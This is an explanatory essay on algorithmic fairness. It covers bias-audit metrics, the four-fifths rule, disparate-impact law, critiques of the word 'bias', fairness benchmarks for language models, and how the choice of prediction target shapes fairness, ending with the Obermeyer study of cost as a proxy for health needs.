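# Algorithmic fairness as non-discrimination, and its critics

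## What a bias audit measures and the idea of fairness behind it

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when computer systems score, rank or select people fairly. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, and hospitals to choose patients for extra care. The research draws on computer science, law and philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* traces the field's current debates to a single dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate who will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the score wrongly marked Black defendants as future offenders at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

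The usual way to check a system of this kind is a bias audit. An auditor sorts the people the system has dealt with into groups, often by race or sex, and compares what share of each group the system selected and how often it was wrong about the group's members. The auditor may also inspect the data the system learned from. Both procedures rest on a view that can be called fairness as non-discrimination: a system is fair if it does not discriminate between groups, and discrimination means bias.

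### From past cases to a decision

A hospital might have extra nursing care for only some of its patients and want to give it to those who would otherwise end up in the emergency ward. Its records show each past patient's age, diagnoses and prescriptions, and whether an emergency admission followed within a year. The emergency admission entry is the target variable, the recorded outcome that developers train the system to predict. A learning algorithm searches the records for a rule that links the other entries to the target, and the hospital applies that rule to new patients. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, in the chapter *Introduction* of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, point out that the rule can be no more reliable than the examples it was learned from, and that examples drawn from human society usually reflect its prejudices and inequalities.

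What the rule produces is a score, typically a number between 0 and 1. It estimates the share of people with similar records who go on to have the outcome. A score of 0.7 decides nothing yet. The hospital still has to set a threshold above which it flags a patient for the programme, and the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. As the chapter *Classification* shows, if both mistakes cost the same, the hospital makes the fewest errors by flagging everyone above one half. The general case takes one more line. For a patient with score *r*, offering a place wastes it with probability 1 − *r*, and withholding it misses a sick person with probability *r*. Flagging is therefore the cheaper course when

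*r* > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a missed patient is four times as bad as a wasted place, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.2. Somebody at the hospital has to choose that figure of four, because the records don't contain it.

The calculation treats the outcome as unaffected by what the hospital does. This assumption fails once the programme is running, because if the extra nursing keeps a flagged patient out of the emergency ward, that patient will look like a false alarm in the records.

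### The metrics, on one group of 1,000 people

Suppose the hospital tests the system on 1,000 past patients, all from one group and from before the programme existed, so the auditor already knows what happened to each of them.

| | Had the outcome | Did not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of the group that actually has the outcome, is 50%. The system is right about 700 people, so its accuracy is 70%. Accuracy does not distinguish between the two kinds of error, and most of the dispute over fairness is about the difference between them.

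The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by everyone who lacks the outcome, which here is 100 ÷ 500, or 20%. An easy mistake is to divide by the 400 people flagged, which gives 25%, the share of flags that are false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the false positive rate in this second way, although the ProPublica comparison it describes used the first. The false negative rate is the number of people missed divided by everyone who has the outcome, which here is 200 ÷ 500, or 40%.

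A bias metric compares a number of this sort between one group and another. Researchers have proposed dozens of these metrics, but *Classification* sorts them into three families, according to whether the auditor compares selection rates, error rates, or how much evidence a flag or score provides.

Demographic parity belongs to the first family. It holds when the system selects the same share of each group. Here the system selects 40% of one group, so it would have to select 120 people from a second group of 300. The result doesn't depend on who was actually going to fall ill.

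Equalized odds takes actual outcomes into account by requiring every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. In this case, those rates are 20% and 40%, whatever the second group's size or base rate. Some auditors require only one of the two rates to match. Which rate matters more depends on the consequences of being flagged. In the care programme, people the system misses lose out, whereas in a bail decision, a person wrongly flagged may be held in jail. An audit report that does not define "positive" is almost no help in judging which rate matters more.

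Predictive parity means that the share of flagged people who have the outcome is the same in both groups. In the example, 300 of the 400 people flagged have it, or 75%, so predictive parity holds if the share is also 75% in the other group.

Calibration within groups has to be checked using the scores themselves, which the table above leaves out. It holds when, in every group, the share of people with a given score who have the outcome equals that score. For example, among patients who score 0.7, 70% of the men and 70% of the women must have the outcome. Terminology varies between sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "predictive parity" for the requirement that the same score be equally predictive in each group, which is closer to calibration. Calibration guarantees a rate only across all the people who share a score, so a calibrated 0.7 should not be read as a fact about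 one patient.

Models are often calibrated across groups without any deliberate effort. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan trained an ordinary model to predict income from US Census Bureau survey data for California, Texas and Florida. They took no steps to make it fair, yet its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. Equal error rates do not arise automatically in this way. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect system generally cannot satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds.

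The four-fifths rule is a cruder relative of demographic parity. It flags a selection process when

selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group with the highest rate < 0.8.

If the 1,000 people were job applicants and the highest selection rate of any group was 40%, a group with a rate below 32% would trigger the four-fifths rule. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against discrimination at work, adopted the rule together with three other federal bodies in 1978. The current text (EEOC, 2024) allows exceptions in both directions. An employer who hires five of ten men and three of ten women has a ratio of 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8, and the numbers are too small to prove anything. An employer who hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.9. But chance would almost never produce such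 a gap, and it may still count as adverse impact under the guidelines.

Programmers have tended to drop these qualifications. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) trace how programmers turned the ratio into a "disparate impact" metric in fairness software, as if it were the legal test. Regulators meant it as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to examine more closely. Watkins and Chen found no official reason for the 80% figure; by one anecdotal account, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance.

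### What a dataset audit looks for

None of these metrics tests whether the "had the outcome" column is accurate. A dataset audit examines the records from which the system learned. One of the more useful checklists for this comes from medicine. *Beyond bias and discrimination* (Giovanola and Tiribelli, 2022) adopts it from work by Alvin Rajkomar and colleagues.

The simplest fault is that the data include too few people from a group for the system to learn the pattern that holds for them. In other cases the people are included but some of their entries are missing. Nurses take fewer vital signs from patients in isolation, for example, so a model may fail to detect that such a patient is getting worse. Sometimes the entries exist but carry less information, as when a photograph shows a melanoma less clearly on dark skin. A dataset may also suit the population it describes but not the one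 on which the system is used. Giovanola and Tiribelli give the example of Watson for Oncology, a cancer system trained mainly on Western data, which did worse for patients in China.

A faulty label is harder to find because the table looks complete. An employer trying to predict who will be a good employee may use past performance reviews as the target, and the system then learns whatever prejudices the managers had. Counting rows won't reveal this, so the auditor has to ask how each label was assigned. In collections of text and images, auditors also search for offensive content such as slurs.

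Even data that seem unrelated to people can raise the problem. Boston collected pothole reports through an app that used the sensors in residents' smartphones. The chapter *Introduction* notes that the resulting map reflected smartphone ownership, which was higher in wealthy districts than in poor ones or those with many elderly residents.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

A gap in a metric is a difference between groups, which may or may not be discrimination. Moral philosophy and law both distinguish two forms of discrimination.

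Direct discrimination is treating people worse because of the group they belong to, as when an employer rejects applicants for being women. The chapter *Relative notions of fairness* treats an employer who guesses applicants' sex from their first names in order to reject the women as no better, since the purpose is the same. Indirect discrimination can occur without such a purpose, when a rule that does not mention a group puts it at a systematic disadvantage and the decision maker has no good enough reason for the rule. If an accounting firm requires a certificate that men hold more often than women, whether the rule is discriminatory depends largely on whether the work calls for the certificate.

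Learning systems make this distinction less clear. A developer can delete the column for sex and change the system's behavior very little, because dozens of weak signals, each slightly more common among women, together identify most women in the data. This can happen without anyone intending it.

US law calls the two forms of discrimination disparate treatment and disparate impact. The second entered employment law in 1971 with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the Supreme Court barred a power company from requiring a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. These requirements had little to do with the work and disproportionately excluded Black workers, though lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, describes the three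 steps of a disparate-impact case today. The complainant first shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer may answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. A bias metric helps with the first step, but an audit that stops there doesn't address whether the practice is justified or whether a better alternative exists.

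In the same opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel attacks the doctrine it describes, arguing that a disparity should lead to liability only where it points strongly to hidden intent. It considers the EEOC guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule unconstitutional because they require less than that. Its main concern is that employers who fear a bad ratio will start choosing people by race to repair it. The opinion does not bind the courts, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises them. But enforcement is shrinking. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported in July that the US Education Department would from then on count only intentional discrimination in schools. The EEOC has sent a plan to withdraw its guidelines to the White House for review,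 according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review gives January 2027 as the projected effective date, though the commission had issued no final rule when the Review reported this.

Lawyers on the two sides of this dispute can agree that a ratio is 0.7 but disagree about what it shows. One side treats it as, at most, a clue that somebody meant to discriminate, while the other treats it as evidence of a barrier that the employer has to justify, whatever anyone intended.

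### The equation and the two charges against it

Giovanola and Tiribelli, two moral philosophers, think that the problem starts before anyone picks a metric. They reviewed how writers on machine learning in health care use the word "fairness" and found that these writers reduce fairness to non-discrimination, and non-discrimination to the absence of bias. The writers then treat fairness as a matter of distribution, of who gets how much. The three standards of fairness they found in the medical literature are all distributive: patients in each group should benefit equally from the model, or the model should be equally accurate for them, or it should allocate resources to them at equal rates. In a companion paper, *Weapons of moral construction?* (2022), Giovanola and Tiribelli extend the inquiry to algorithmic decisions in general. Their own account of fairness also includes how people stand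 in relation to one another and respect for each person as a particular individual.

One of their examples shows why they distrust the second substitution. A health insurer removes race and other sensitive traits from its model, then uses the model to charge smokers more. In the United States, smoking is especially common among people who live in harsh conditions and already struggle to get care. Charging smokers more therefore makes an existing disadvantage worse, even though smoking seems a neutral fact about a person's choices.

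Giovanola and Tiribelli base their diagnosis on a reading of the literature rather than a count of papers, and some of what they read fits it badly. Rajkomar's checklist has an entry for "agency bias", which arises when the groups affected by a model have no say in how developers build and test it. That is a complaint about power, so writers who raise it seem to care about more than distribution. But the checklist still classes it as a "bias", next to missing vital signs, which is more or less what Giovanola and Tiribelli object to.

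Two separate charges come out of this, and they need separate answers.

Critics say that equating fairness with non-discrimination is vague, because a metric does not identify the wrong behind a disparity. Suppose a company selects 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women. The ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. Perhaps the system learned from the reviews of a manager who despised women. It may have picked up a requirement that has no bearing on the job. Or it may be predicting performance accurately, and fewer women qualify because earlier employers refused to train them. The ratio is the same in each case, but the wrong, if there is one, and the remedy differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds "a hole at its very center" in the literature because scholars argue over measures without having said what they take fairness to require.

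Critics also call this idea of fairness partial, meaning that some unfairness leaves every metric unchanged. *Classification* imagines a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. Demographic parity holds, and the second group will soon have a poor record through no fault of its own. But an auditor who compared error rates would catch this, so the example shows only that one metric can miss what another finds. The hospital example supports the stronger claim if the second group has exactly the same table as the first. All the metrics now match, yet in each group the system still passes over 200 people who needed care. If the hospital also refuses to give them a reason or hear an appeal, the metrics don't change. These patients have what philosophers call a non-comparative complaint, which is that they got less than they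 were owed, regardless of how anyone else was treated. A defender can answer that such treatment is wrong without being *unfair*, and some scholars do reserve the word "fairness" for comparisons. This answer preserves the equation of fairness with non-discrimination by narrowing what "fairness" covers, but an organisation that accepts it can no longer present clean metrics as proof that it treats people justly.

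Defenders of bias audits point out that discrimination is a real wrong and that counting has exposed it. The critics do not dispute that it is wrong. For Giovanola and Tiribelli, wrongful discrimination denies people their standing as moral equals. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that automated screening can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain, and that disparate-impact law is one of the few tools available for holding anyone accountable. Because each applicant sees only their own rejection, the pattern appears only when someone adds the rejections up.

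Amazon's free same-day delivery is an example. In 2016 Bloomberg reporters compared the neighbourhoods where the company offered the service with the people who lived in them. In many US cities, according to the chapter *Introduction*, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. Amazon replied that it had chosen neighbourhoods based on cost and efficiency and that race was not an explicit factor. That may well be true, and if so, nobody would have found the disparity by reading the company's rules.

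*Classification* also argues that a company that has to measure and report its errors by group has an incentive to collect better data and build a better model for the group it serves worst. If the errors still do not fall, the company has to ask whether it should use such a system for that decision.

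## Saying which wrong the word bias stands for

A company that wants to close a gap in its error rates first has to say what is wrong with the gap. The usual answer is that the system is biased. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, define bias in its most neutral sense as a systematic deviation from a norm or standard. By that definition, nobody can tell whether a system is biased without naming a standard, and a system can meet one standard while violating another.

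### One model judged by three standards

Fazelpour and Danks give the example of a university that uses past students' records to predict which new students will succeed. Suppose racism there has held back Black students, so that 60% of them graduate, compared with 80% of white students. A model predicts exactly these rates for the next intake. It has no statistical bias, because its predictions match the record. It may well be morally biased, since it carries the effects of past racism into its predictions about people who have not yet enrolled. If the developers add 20 percentage points to every Black applicant's predicted chance of graduating, they deliberately introduce a statistical bias and may remove the moral one.

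Whether the model harms a group depends on what the university does with the predictions. Black applicants lose places if it uses the original model to reject applicants, but Black students get more help if it uses the same model to assign tutors. Using the "corrected" model to assign tutors would do harm, because students who still face the same obstacles would appear to need no support.

"Bias" in an audit could therefore mean that the predictions fit the data badly, that the model relies on something it ought to ignore, or that a group ends up worse off. Better data might fix a poor fit, but it would not stop a university from using an accurate model to exclude people.

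Abeba Birhane's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes "algorithmic bias" as shorthand for problems at every stage, from framing the task to using the finished system. She also reports that Black feminist scholars and scholars of science and technology object to the term. They argue that such an abstract word makes racism or misogyny sound like an accidental side effect for which nobody is accountable.

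### Measuring something nobody can observe

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply to algorithms the methods social scientists use to measure things they cannot see. A construct is an abstraction such as socioeconomic status, teaching ability or the risk of reoffending. Its operationalisation is the observable things, and the assumptions about them, that researchers use to put a number on it. COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, operationalises reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which includes false arrests and leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest. Jacobs and Wallach think that many of the harms people blame on algorithms come from mismatches between a construct and its operationalisation, as when a hospital model used the cost of care to measure the need for it.

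They would test a measurement for reliability first. If the construct has not changed, a second measurement should give a similar result. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

Construct validity, or how well a measurement captures the concept it is supposed to measure, is harder to establish. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven tests and treat it as a matter of degree. An auditor could apply these tests to the selection-rate ratio behind the four-fifths rule, taking the ratio as a measure of discrimination in hiring.

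Face validity means only that the numbers look plausible. The ratio has it, since a firm that hires men and never hires women scores zero. Content validity means that the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. The ratio has poor content validity because it leaves out whether the work justifies the requirement that produced the gap, and it includes differences that schools and earlier employers created.

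A measure lacks discriminant validity when it accidentally captures another construct. Suppose a firm hires 40 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 50 female applicants, so the ratio of women's hiring rate to men's is 1. The firm then advertises more widely, and 100 women apply, of whom it hires 30. The figures for men stay the same. The ratio falls to 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold, although the firm now hires 50% more women. The change is partly in who applied, and the ratio cannot separate that from how the firm treated applicants.

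To test convergent validity, the auditor needs a different measure already known to work, perhaps an experiment that sends employers matched applications under men's and women's names. Agreement with another measure that has the same flaw proves little. Jacobs and Wallach expect, for example, that COMPAS scores would agree with other scores that rely on arrests.

Predictive validity is whether a measure predicts things that should go along with discrimination but were not used in the calculation, such as complaints from applicants. Jacobs and Wallach admit that the line between this and hypothesis validity is not always clear. To test hypothesis validity, an auditor might check whether the gap shrinks when recruiters cannot see names, as one would expect if they were discriminating.

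The last test, consequential validity, covers the effects of using the measure. An employer might choose applicants by sex just to correct the ratio, much as the Office of Legal Counsel fears employers will choose them by race.

On this evidence, the ratio can serve as the rule of thumb that regulators intended, but it is too crude to measure discrimination. The tests take time, as Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge, but people who design metrics can carry them out. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) applies the same tests to the measure it proposes of how far search rankings convey gender stereotypes.

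### What language researchers meant by bias

Critics have tested the charge of vagueness most thoroughly in research on systems that process language. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) tried to find every paper on social bias in such systems. They searched the field's main archive for "bias" and "fairness" up to May 2020, excluded papers that used the words in an unrelated technical sense, followed citations in both directions and checked the leading conferences. They found 146 papers, all on written text. For each paper, they recorded which harm it gave as its motivation and, separately, which harm its technique measured or reduced.

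They divided the harms into two kinds, a distinction the field still uses. A system causes allocational (or allocative) harm when it distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs, unfairly between groups. It causes representational harm when it portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists.

| Harm | Papers giving it as a motivation | Papers with a technique for it |
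|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations with a group's language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

(Some papers count in more than one row, and the table omits 20 surveys and similar papers.)

The top row is the most damaging. Researchers would justify a paper by the jobs that people might lose to a prejudiced résumé filter, and then measure which words a system treated as similar. Of the papers, 32% had no apparent moral motivation and were often motivated by the system's performance instead. Deciding what motivates a paper takes judgement, and Blodgett and colleagues were arguing for a position, but borderline cases can hardly explain a drop from 30 to 4.

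The survey also found that papers used the phrase "racial bias" for different problems. Some reported it in embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a system represents words, because names associated with African Americans lay closer to unpleasant words. Others reported it in software that rated the emotion of a sentence differently when the name in it changed. Still others reported it in moderation tools that scored tweets in African-American English as more offensive. The moderation tools treat people unfairly because of how they write, while the other cases concern how a system treats text *about* people. Reducing one of these measures of bias gives no reason to expect the others to fall.

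In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett and four colleagues examined four benchmarks (standard sets of test items) made up of paired sentences meant to reveal stereotypes. Using the same measurement approach as Jacobs and Wallach, they found that the benchmarks often did not make clear what they measured and relied on unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is. Both studies describe the field as it was before ChatGPT.

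### Why portrayal fits group metrics badly

Most writing on algorithmic fairness concerns allocation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the usual metrics were designed for it. To compute a false positive rate, an auditor needs a list of people, a decision about each and a record of what later happened to them. A system-generated story about a nurse includes none of this information. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that generated text and images often don't correspond to any particular individual, and sometimes don't correspond to any identifiable race.

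It is also unclear what the proportions should be. An image search for "CEO" could show women in half the results, or in the same proportion as among actual chief executives where the user lives. Anthis and colleagues treat this as an open question. Parity can also be irrelevant, since a system that insulted every religion equally often would satisfy it.

Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to treat representational harm as harmful in its own right, whether or not anyone is denied a job because of it. An auditor can still count how many surgeons in a thousand generated stories are men, but then has to defend a view of what share would be acceptable.

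### When identical treatment is the mistake

In February 2024, Google's Gemini model generated images of racially diverse Nazis. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) take this as a sign that the field confuses distinguishing between groups with wronging them. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 assume a fair model treats groups identically. More than half also didn't specify whether the right answer should reflect the world as it is or as it should be, so the vagueness that Blodgett and colleagues had criticized in their survey persisted.

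Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. In each benchmark, half the questions should be answered by distinguishing between groups and half without doing so. Four benchmarks are about facts. One of these covers US law and includes a question about which job candidates a synagogue may limit its search to. The other four are about values, and include a question about which of two insulting sentences does more harm when one of them matches a stereotype.

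They score the answers in two ways. Suppose a model picks the right group on 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly draws a distinction on 200 questions that don't. Its "difference awareness" is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 0.6. Its "contextual awareness" is 600 ÷ (600 + 200), or 0.75. The second score falls when a model draws distinctions everywhere. A model that guesses at random scores one third on both.

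The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. The two that looked fairest on popular benchmarks, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored between 0.95 and 1.0 on those but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. The researchers then gave three of the larger models the kind of instructions developers use to reduce bias, such as to avoid stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation now answered that neither sex was.

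The factual questions are stronger evidence than the questions about values, because a model that gets the law wrong is wrong whatever one thinks about fairness. One of the values questions is scored on whether the model says that more effort should go into recruiting Black management analysts than white ones, and a reader who opposes affirmative action will not see a low score there as a fault. Wang and colleagues accept this, and advise users to pick the benchmarks whose values they share and to avoid averaging across them. They also concede that multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use.

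Whether a model appears biased can depend on the form of the question. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) tested the same models by asking about groups separately and by forcing a comparison between them. The models were almost consistently unbiased when asked about each group separately, but showed severe stereotypical preferences when forced to compare them. An employer whose software rates applications one at a time could therefore need a different test of the same model than an employer whose software ranks applicants against each other.

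### Whether a general-purpose model could pass at all

Anthis and colleagues go further. They take the established definitions of fairness one at a time and argue that no general-purpose language model can meet them.

The old approach of hiding the sensitive trait from the system is hard to apply to language models, which have no column for sex that a developer could delete. They learn from ordinary writing, which is full of such traits, and can guess a person's age, location and gender from Reddit profiles. Deleting the traits would also damage the text. For example, if a sentence says that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal, deleting the mention of Portugal would remove the explanation.

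Group metrics such as equalized odds have to be computed on a particular population. A tool for predicting reoffending serves one jurisdiction, so its developers can check it on the people there. A chatbot is not limited to one population, and Anthis and colleagues cite a proof by Lechner and others that no nontrivial model can be fair on every population it might be used on. Requirements also conflict between uses, since a lender may want the model to ignore gender, while a doctor needs it to take account of pregnancy. And two components that are each fair can make an unfair system when one feeds the other, so a developer cannot show that a system is fair by checking each part separately.

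Anthis and colleagues prove less than the word "impossibility" in their title suggests. They say that they did not develop their argument mathematically, that it might not apply to a new definition of fairness designed for general-purpose systems, and that they have not measured how far a model could partly satisfy the existing definitions. The argument also doesn't cover narrow uses. A hospital that uses a language model to flag patients for extra nursing has a population, a decision and eventually an outcome, so it can compute every metric in an ordinary audit. But it cannot rely on the company that made the model to certify that it is fair, and Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend evaluation in a specific context.

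### Whether a bias score predicts behaviour in use

Developers still publish general scores. Google and Anthropic tested models on the Bias Benchmark for QA, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer it. Such a score is useful to a hospital or a school only if it predicts what the model will do there.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested this for stereotypes about gender and occupation. They used three standard measurements based on short, artificial prompts. In one, the model reads that a physician hired a secretary "because he was overwhelmed with clients" and has to say who "he" is. They then asked the models to write things people might want: a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a given job, a profile of an imaginary user for a product designer, and a passage for someone learning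 English. For each task and each of 40 occupations, they generated 30 or 64 texts, depending on the model, and counted the pronouns.

Three formulas turned the counts into scores, and they can give different scores for the same texts. Suppose a model makes 80% of its engineers men and 80% of its nurses women. "Neutrality" averages the gap between the shares of men and women in each job, regardless of which is larger, and gives 0.6. "Skew" averages the same gaps but counts those in favor of women as negative, so the two jobs cancel out and the score is zero. "Stereotype" subtracts the share of texts that defy the stereotype from the share that fit it, and gives 0.6. If the model instead made 80% of its engineers women and 80% of its nurses men, neutrality and skew would stay the same, but the stereotype score would become −0.6.

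Lum and colleagues tested seven models, including three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The middle size was the least biased of the three on every standard measurement. But it was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of formula and realistic task, while picking a size at random would have identified the least biased one in about three. The four Google models showed a similar pattern.

The study makes only nine comparisons, which share the same models and prompts, and it covers one kind of stereotype. The researchers also wrote the prompts themselves rather than collecting them from users. But the result is awkward even for people who favour realistic tests, because results on the realistic tasks were inconsistent with one another too, so a model that does well on bedtime stories may do badly on language lessons. The published version, by Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), concludes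 that there may not yet be evidence to justify standard benchmarks as reliable proxies for bias in the world.

Someone choosing among dozens of models cannot run a separate study for every possible use. *Textual Entailment is not a Better Bias Metric than Token Probability* (2025) therefore examines a compromise between such studies and the usual method, which measures the probability a model assigns to a stereotyped wording. The compromise is a more realistic task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Across nine models from three families, each under three debiasing conditions, the two methods gave significantly different results, and the paper concludes that the more realistic one is no better.

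General quality is not a reliable guide either. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examines 24 reward models, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training. Those that ranked higher on a standard benchmark avoided racial and religious stereotypes more often, but this correlation came from differences between families of models. Within a family, the correlations were near zero (−0.06 and −0.01), so a developer choosing between two reward models from the same family would learn almost nothing about stereotypes from their ranking.

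The newest results differ on whether a model's associations predict its behaviour. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) finds that the links a model makes between groups and social status do not reliably predict whether its decisions are biased. A model may have learned an association without acting on it, for instance because it has stronger and more relevant evidence. *RPAM* (2026) presents a metric of associations that predicts well what models write. Both could be right, since writing a stereotyped sentence and choosing the wrong applicant are different behaviours. For an allocative decision, it is still safer to test the decision directly than to infer bias from associations.

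### Measuring a vague concept anyway

Defenders of measurement have a good reply to the charge of vagueness. Poverty rates are useful even though people disagree about what poverty is, because statisticians say where they have drawn the line. Jacobs and Wallach likewise ask only that researchers state which understanding of fairness they have measured. They consider it impractical, for a concept this contested, to require everyone to agree on its meaning before calling a measurement valid, as some traditions in social science do.

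Defining a measure clearly doesn't make it valid. The makers of COMPAS defined reoffending exactly, but their definition still counts false arrests. Data can't settle which understanding to adopt, either. Scantamburlo (2021), in *Non-empirical problems in fair machine learning*, accepts that the existing metrics are essential for combating discrimination, but argues that turning fairness into metrics raises conceptual questions that empirical work alone can't answer. Jacobs and Wallach add that when experts debate values in mathematical terms, the people most affected have trouble joining in.

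A clear definition of bias lets others find mistakes in it. DiscrimEval, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues criticise, measures discrimination by how much the probability of a "yes" decision varies between demographic groups. Its questions cover loans, jobs and whether to go on a date with someone. Wang and colleagues object that a person may reasonably prefer to date people of a certain age or gender. They could make this objection because the definition was explicit, and a bank that agrees with them can keep the loan questions and drop the dating ones.

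Blodgett and colleagues ask for the same openness about which behaviour of the system is harmful, in what way, to whom and why. For the company in the earlier example, which selects 40% of men and 30% of women, "the system is biased against women" would not be enough. The auditor might write that the system favours applicants with a certificate the work does not require, and so rejects women who could do the job. Someone can then check whether the job needs the certificate.

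## Choosing what the system predicts

Somebody has usually decided what a system predicts before an auditor can identify the wrong behind a gap. Institutions have aims such as caring for the sickest patients or hiring good workers, but their records have no column for "sickest" or "good". In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) give the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff. The firm doesn't measure how personable people are, but it records sales, so it defines a "good" applicant as one with high predicted sales. Data scientists call this translation of an aim into a prediction target "problem formulation".

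Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, compare the aims of eight widely used systems with their target variables. These are five of them:

| System | What the institution wants to know | What the system predicts |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (courts) | Risk of releasing a defendant before trial | A new arrest within two years, or failure to appear in court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool (child welfare) | Child maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or repeated referrals, within two years |
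| Navigate (universities) | Who will drop out | Varies, for example enrolment until the next autumn |
| Upstart (loans) | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
| ImpactPro (health care) | Medical risk | Health-care costs |

The right-hand column lists what institutions happen to record. A parent can mistreat a child without anyone reporting it, and a student who moves to another city may count as a dropout.

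The choice of target can disadvantage one group in several ways. If the target is sales, men may have higher figures because the firm gives them the richer territories. The record may be less accurate for one group, as when performance reviews reflect managers' prejudices. Or the available data may predict the outcome less well for one group. In a US disparate-impact case, a plaintiff may also be able to point to a different target as an equally effective alternative that the employer refused.

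Often nobody examines the choice of target. According to *FairTargetSim* (2024), which presents a simulator for comparing two targets, developers may take the target as given and focus on data quality and accuracy, while hiring managers don't realise that the choice affects fairness.

### Predicting cost to find the sickest patients

The best-known case is a commercial system that American health systems and insurers use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The system predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital automatically identified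 patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling others above the 55th.

The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. If the score means the same thing for both groups, then for every score *r*

average outcome of Black patients with score *r* = average outcome of white patients with score *r*.

This is the idea behind calibration, applied to amounts instead of yes-or-no outcomes. Whether the system passed depended on which outcome the researchers used.

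| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The system passes a fairness test based on cost, where Black and white patients differ by only 3% or 4%, but fails one based on illness. At the score that triggers automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. Across the range of scores, they also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

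Both results can be true because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other likely causes, including transport, work and childcare, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and distrust of the health system. A model that predicts cost accurately will reproduce this gap.

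An auditor who compared selection rates would have wrongly concluded that the system disadvantaged white patients. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those the system selected automatically, so it selected them at about 1.6 times the white rate. Dividing the white rate by the Black rate gives 0.63, well below the four-fifths threshold. The system selected Black patients at a higher rate because they were sicker, and if places were to go to the sickest patients, that rate should have been higher still.

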